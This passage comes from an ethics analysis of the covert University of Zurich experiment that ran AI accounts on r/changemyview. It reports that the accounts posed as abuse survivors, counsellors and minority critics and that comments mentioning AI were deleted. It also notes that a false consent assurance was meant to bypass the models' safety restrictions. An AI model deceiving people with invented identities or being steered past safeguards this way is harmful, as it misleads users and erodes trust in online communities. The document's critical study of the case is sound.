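- The research could not "practicably" go ahead without the waiver.
- The researchers gave subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The US government has since revised this text, which never bound a Swiss university, but Swiss standards are similar. In the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags*, the ethics committee quotes the Swiss Psychological Society's code, which lets researchers deceive people only if the expected benefit outweighs the deception and no honest method would serve the purpose. The committee adds that researchers must reveal the deception at the end. The guide dates from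 September 2025, after the scandal, so it is better evidence of what the committee expects now than of what it told this team.

### Whether the experiment needed secrecy

The researchers' defence was that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that OPs had asked for counterarguments anyway.

The CMV Mod Team answered that members do not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon, and that the forum rejects undisclosed AI "as a core value". The moderators are right, because a user who posts under rules that ban undisclosed AI is inviting people to reply, and it is hard to read that invitation as including software.

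Whether the study needed deception depends on the question it was meant to answer. Researchers can study whether LLMs persuade people by recruiting volunteers, as many have done, but only a covert study can show how often unsuspecting forum users award deltas to hidden AI accounts. Almost any deception would count as necessary if researchers could define their question narrowly enough, so the value of the answer matters too. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception in research, but that informed consent underpins respect for persons.

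The team could have consulted the moderators without alerting any OPs, so the need to keep OPs unaware doesn't explain why it didn't. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have required the moderators' authorisation. She compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they start. The moderators say they would have refused. The researchers may have expected this, which would explain why they didn't ask, but it is a poor reason not to.

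Some scholars think that people demand consent too readily. A post in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) defends certain experiments without consent on the grounds that the alternative is often worse, because a company or government would otherwise impose an untested practice on everyone. This argument fits a company that is about to change its product anyway, but it fits the Reddit experiment poorly because the AI comments would not have existed without the experiment. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested a different defence, that the forum might already have been so full of automated manipulation that the study added little harm. If so, that was a much better reason to study the existing bots than to add new ones.

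### Invented identities and the human check

According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. One claimed to have received poor care in a foreign hospital.

The researchers' argument for secrecy doesn't justify the invented identities. An account can hide that an AI wrote its comments without having a life story, and the researchers could have told the models to argue without one. Inventing identities subjects people to the same deception the test is supposed to warn about, even though a defender might say that a realistic test needs them because a malicious operator would use them.

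The possible harms depend on the invented identity. A fake counsellor could give bad advice to someone in distress, and a fake survivor could lead someone to disclose what they would tell only another survivor. A fake Black critic of Black Lives Matter gives readers false evidence of what Black people think, which affects people who never saw the thread.

The university called the risks minimal, and the researchers said the bot had done little harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, Retraction Watch reported. Fiesler wrote that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not low risk, and that the discussion under the moderators' announcement already showed harm. Hurst defines a low-risk study as one with only the risks of daily life, and thinks this study probably didn't qualify because of the fake trauma therapist.

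The University of Zurich's ethics committee does not treat everything common as harmless, which weakens one defense the university might offer, that Reddit users meet liars every day. In the university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a form researchers use to decide whether they need a review, the committee contrasts sad music with pictures of war. Both are common in everyday life, but the committee objects to showing the pictures in a study because they can cause violent emotional reactions and people are not usually forced to look at them. An invented story of abuse could affect some readers in much the same way.

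The researchers' main safeguard was to have a team member read every comment for harmful content. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger, who runs online field experiments himself, wondered what the reviewer could have rejected after letting through a comment in which the AI posed as a rape survivor. He also quotes the team's preregistered plan, which allowed the review to take place "before or shortly after" a comment appeared. A late review would not have protected an original poster who had already read the comment. The plan also told the reviewer to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, which helped keep the deception hidden from users.

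The reviewer knew that software had written every comment and that its first-person claims were therefore false, but may have been looking only for dangerous or abusive language. A made-up survivor's story contains none and is objectionable only because it is invented. Hurst admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or an abuse victim, but the reviewer had the actual comments to read.

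### How common the invented identities were

The moderators chose alarming examples. To see how typical these were, Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, label all 1,532 comments in the released archive. A comment counted as adopting an identity if it made a first-person claim to belong to a demographic group, have a profession, or be something like an immigrant or veteran. The LLM also labelled references to other people's identities and several ways of claiming authority.

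| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Referred to the other person's identity or a group's | 707 | 46.1% |
| Either of these | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Claimed personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 59 | 3.9% |
| Disagreed, corrected or reframed | 1,429 | 93.3% |

About a fifth of the comments both adopted an identity and referred to someone else's (calculated from the table). Claims of experience outnumbered adopted identities, presumably because people can say they have seen something happen without revealing much about who they are. Formal credentials were rare, so the accounts mostly posed as ordinary people with relevant personal backgrounds. Jaidka and Ahmed do not publish counts for each type of identity, so the number of fake survivors and counsellors is unknown.

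Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning that relies on mental shortcuts. The LLM detected the availability heuristic (judging how common something is from a vivid example) in 43.8 per cent of comments and the representativeness heuristic (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype) in 40.5 per cent. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but at 24.4 per cent it ranked fifth of the eight biases they looked for.

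These figures are estimates. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels on 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found no systematic errors, but they give no error rate. The labels are not linked to the experiment's conditions or to deltas, and there were no human comments from the same threads for comparison. In the earlier studies they cite, most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority. Some topics invite personal stories more than others, though, which could account for part of the difference.

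Even if the LLM mislabelled many comments, hundreds of invented identities would remain. Whoever read every comment must have noticed the pattern early on, but the team carried on for four months.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that platforms cannot rely on disclosure rules alone and need independent audits of how AI systems establish credibility. Audits may well be useful, but Jaidka and Ahmed's data cannot show that disclosure is insufficient, because none of the accounts in the experiment disclosed that AI wrote their comments. Disclosure would give readers good reason to doubt invented personal details, such as a childhood.

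### Profiling from old posts

Only the Personalization condition used traits that an LLM had inferred from old posts, so the software presumably profiled about a third of the original posters. The moderators objected that the team had targeted people in personal ways they had not signed up for. They also accused it of compiling "as much data on identifying features as possible". That looks overstated because, as the researchers replied, the system used only broad traits such as age and ethnicity.

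The LLM combined remarks from a person's public posts to infer traits such as ethnicity and politics, then passed the result to a system that was trying to change that person's mind. Someone who mentions a family tradition in one forum and complains about taxes in another has not chosen to reveal their ethnicity and politics to everyone they argue with. The inferences could also be wrong, and the poster had no chance to correct them.

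In its guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's ethics committee tells researchers to collect only the demographic data they strictly need, in categories as coarse as possible. The team could argue that it complied, because it used age bands and could not test personalisation without personal traits. But it could have recruited volunteers and asked them for the same details, as Salvi and colleagues did in their trial.

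The committee's current checklist also doesn't clearly cover profiling. Applicants must state whether they will ask participants to reveal sensitive information, but a team that infers it from old comments doesn't ask participants anything. The committee leaves data security to the university's data-protection office, so its approval doesn't show that anyone examined how the team handled the profiles. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the false assurance about users' consent was meant to bypass the models' safety restrictions.

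The label behind Jaidka and Ahmed's 46.1 per cent also covers remarks about groups, such as teenagers or American tourists, which an AI could have made after reading only the post. The figure therefore does not measure how often the accounts used these profiles.

### Telling people afterwards

Hurst would have required the team to tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why it had not asked for consent, and let them withdraw their data. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* reports that current ethics codes contain the same requirements and that these are hard to meet online because participants can leave by closing a browser window.

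The researchers intended to debrief the forum, but they had already written a draft when they approached the moderators. The parts of their notice that the moderators published contain no offer to remove anyone's data. Being able to withdraw one's data mattered much less once the researchers said they had stopped using the dataset.

A forum announcement also doesn't reach people who have stopped reading the forum. The ethics committee advises researchers to inform, as far as possible, even people who drop out of a study early. The closest equivalent here would be the people who wrote the 583 deleted posts, some of whom may have left the forum.

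*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), another Reddit study without informed consent, shows when a general announcement might be defensible. Its accounts gave awards to users and stated this purpose on their profiles. The researchers planned a public post instead of private messages because users were unlikely to remember the interaction. An original poster who has argued with a supposed abuse survivor, or awarded them a delta, is much more likely to remember. The Zurich team's software tracked which posts it had answered, so the team could have tried to contact each poster individually.

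### Harm to the forum

The ethics codes mostly protect individuals. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum as a whole. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch, Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

Even if every original poster had signed a consent form, they could have accepted risks only for themselves, not for everyone else. As the moderators wrote, "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Thousands of other people would still have read the AI comments, and some might have spent an evening arguing with one. The moderators would still have been enforcing a ban that the researchers were secretly breaking, and later visitors would still have had a new reason to doubt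 a stranger's story, even a true one.

Some readers of Retraction Watch thought the trust had been misplaced, since anyone could already run bots on Reddit. Their view has some merit, because people are better off knowing about a real danger. But the researchers could have warned the forum about AI accounts without operating 34 of them. It is hard to say how much trust the forum lost. Fiesler and Gilbert reacted within days of the announcement and had no measurements.

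The researchers could have expected an angry response. *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, a letter Vincent Straub wrote before the scandal, describes survey research on social media experiments. Nearly 40 per cent of users valued transparency most, a larger share than chose the purpose of the research or any other factor, and many found the use of bots ethically troubling. Straub wants the public to help write the rules for such research, for example through citizen juries.

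Moderators are the obvious people to ask in the meantime, although they are unelected. In a milder case, researchers collected and anonymised posts from r/schizophrenia without the approval the forum's rules required, and retracted their paper after complaints. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the moderators then polled members, who chose to keep the approval rule. The moderators also introduced a tag for opting out of research, but nobody used it. Members of that forum, at least, seem content to let moderators decide.

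An absolute veto would let moderators block research into their own conduct. The University of Zurich's committee takes a middle position in its 2026 checklist. It warns that research can harm a group even when it respects each participant's rights, and says that studies of online platforms with their own rules often require cooperation with representatives. Under the checklist, researchers need not follow every local rule, but they must weigh and justify any departure. The Zurich team cited the importance of the topic as its justification, but only after the experiment was over.

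### Other ways to study the question

OpenAI's test, the moderators' preferred example, used downloaded discussions, so it could neither mislead nor persuade the OPs. Munger argues that any difference between OpenAI's results and the Zurich team's must come from the OPs' belief that they were talking to real people. The researchers would presumably say that this was why they used a live forum.

Experiments with volunteers get closer to real persuasion, and they can still withhold a good deal from participants. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from all their participants without telling them whether they would be talking to a human or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told participants at the end who or what had been persuading them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*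 (2026), an AI argued for false claims. Participants knew that it was an AI and that what it told them might be inaccurate, and those who had heard the case for a conspiracy received a correction before they left. These designs cannot measure how people respond when they don't know they are in a study, or how long hidden accounts last on a real platform.

The researchers could have worked with the moderators and still used the real forum, with its own topics and deltas. Members could have agreed to receive some AI-written replies to their posts over a few months, and learned afterwards which ones they were. These volunteers would have been more alert than ordinary users, and probably more interested in AI, so their reactions would have been weak evidence of whether unsuspecting people notice AI replies. Other readers would also have needed some warning. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article,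 drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, proposed asking members in advance whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, and expected most to say no.

The team was right that no alternative would have measured quite the same thing, but flaws in the experiment's design weaken the claim that the knowledge was worth the deception.

### The case for independent research

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an international network of researchers, called the experiment unethical without qualification. Its statement said the team had failed the people the AI may have manipulated, the marginalised groups it impersonated, the forum, and other researchers who depend on public trust. Gilbert wrote the statement with Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, so it is not independent of the criticism at Cornell.

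The Coalition's other concern was that companies would use the scandal as an excuse to shut out researchers who study them. It claims this happened after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook data, and after Facebook's emotion experiment, published in 2014. In that experiment, Facebook secretly altered users' news feeds to test whether moods spread. In *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) traced the anger over the experiment mainly to the unequal relationship between researchers and users. The relationship was also unequal on r/changemyview, where the Zurich team went further than Facebook by inventing the people its subjects talked to.

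The Coalition cites a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a model for the disclosure rules it wants. Such rules would have done little to stop the Zurich team, which always planned to reveal the experiment once it was over. Preventing such a study requires someone with the power to block it beforehand. Neither the ethics committee, whose advice was not binding, nor the moderators, whom nobody asked, had that power.
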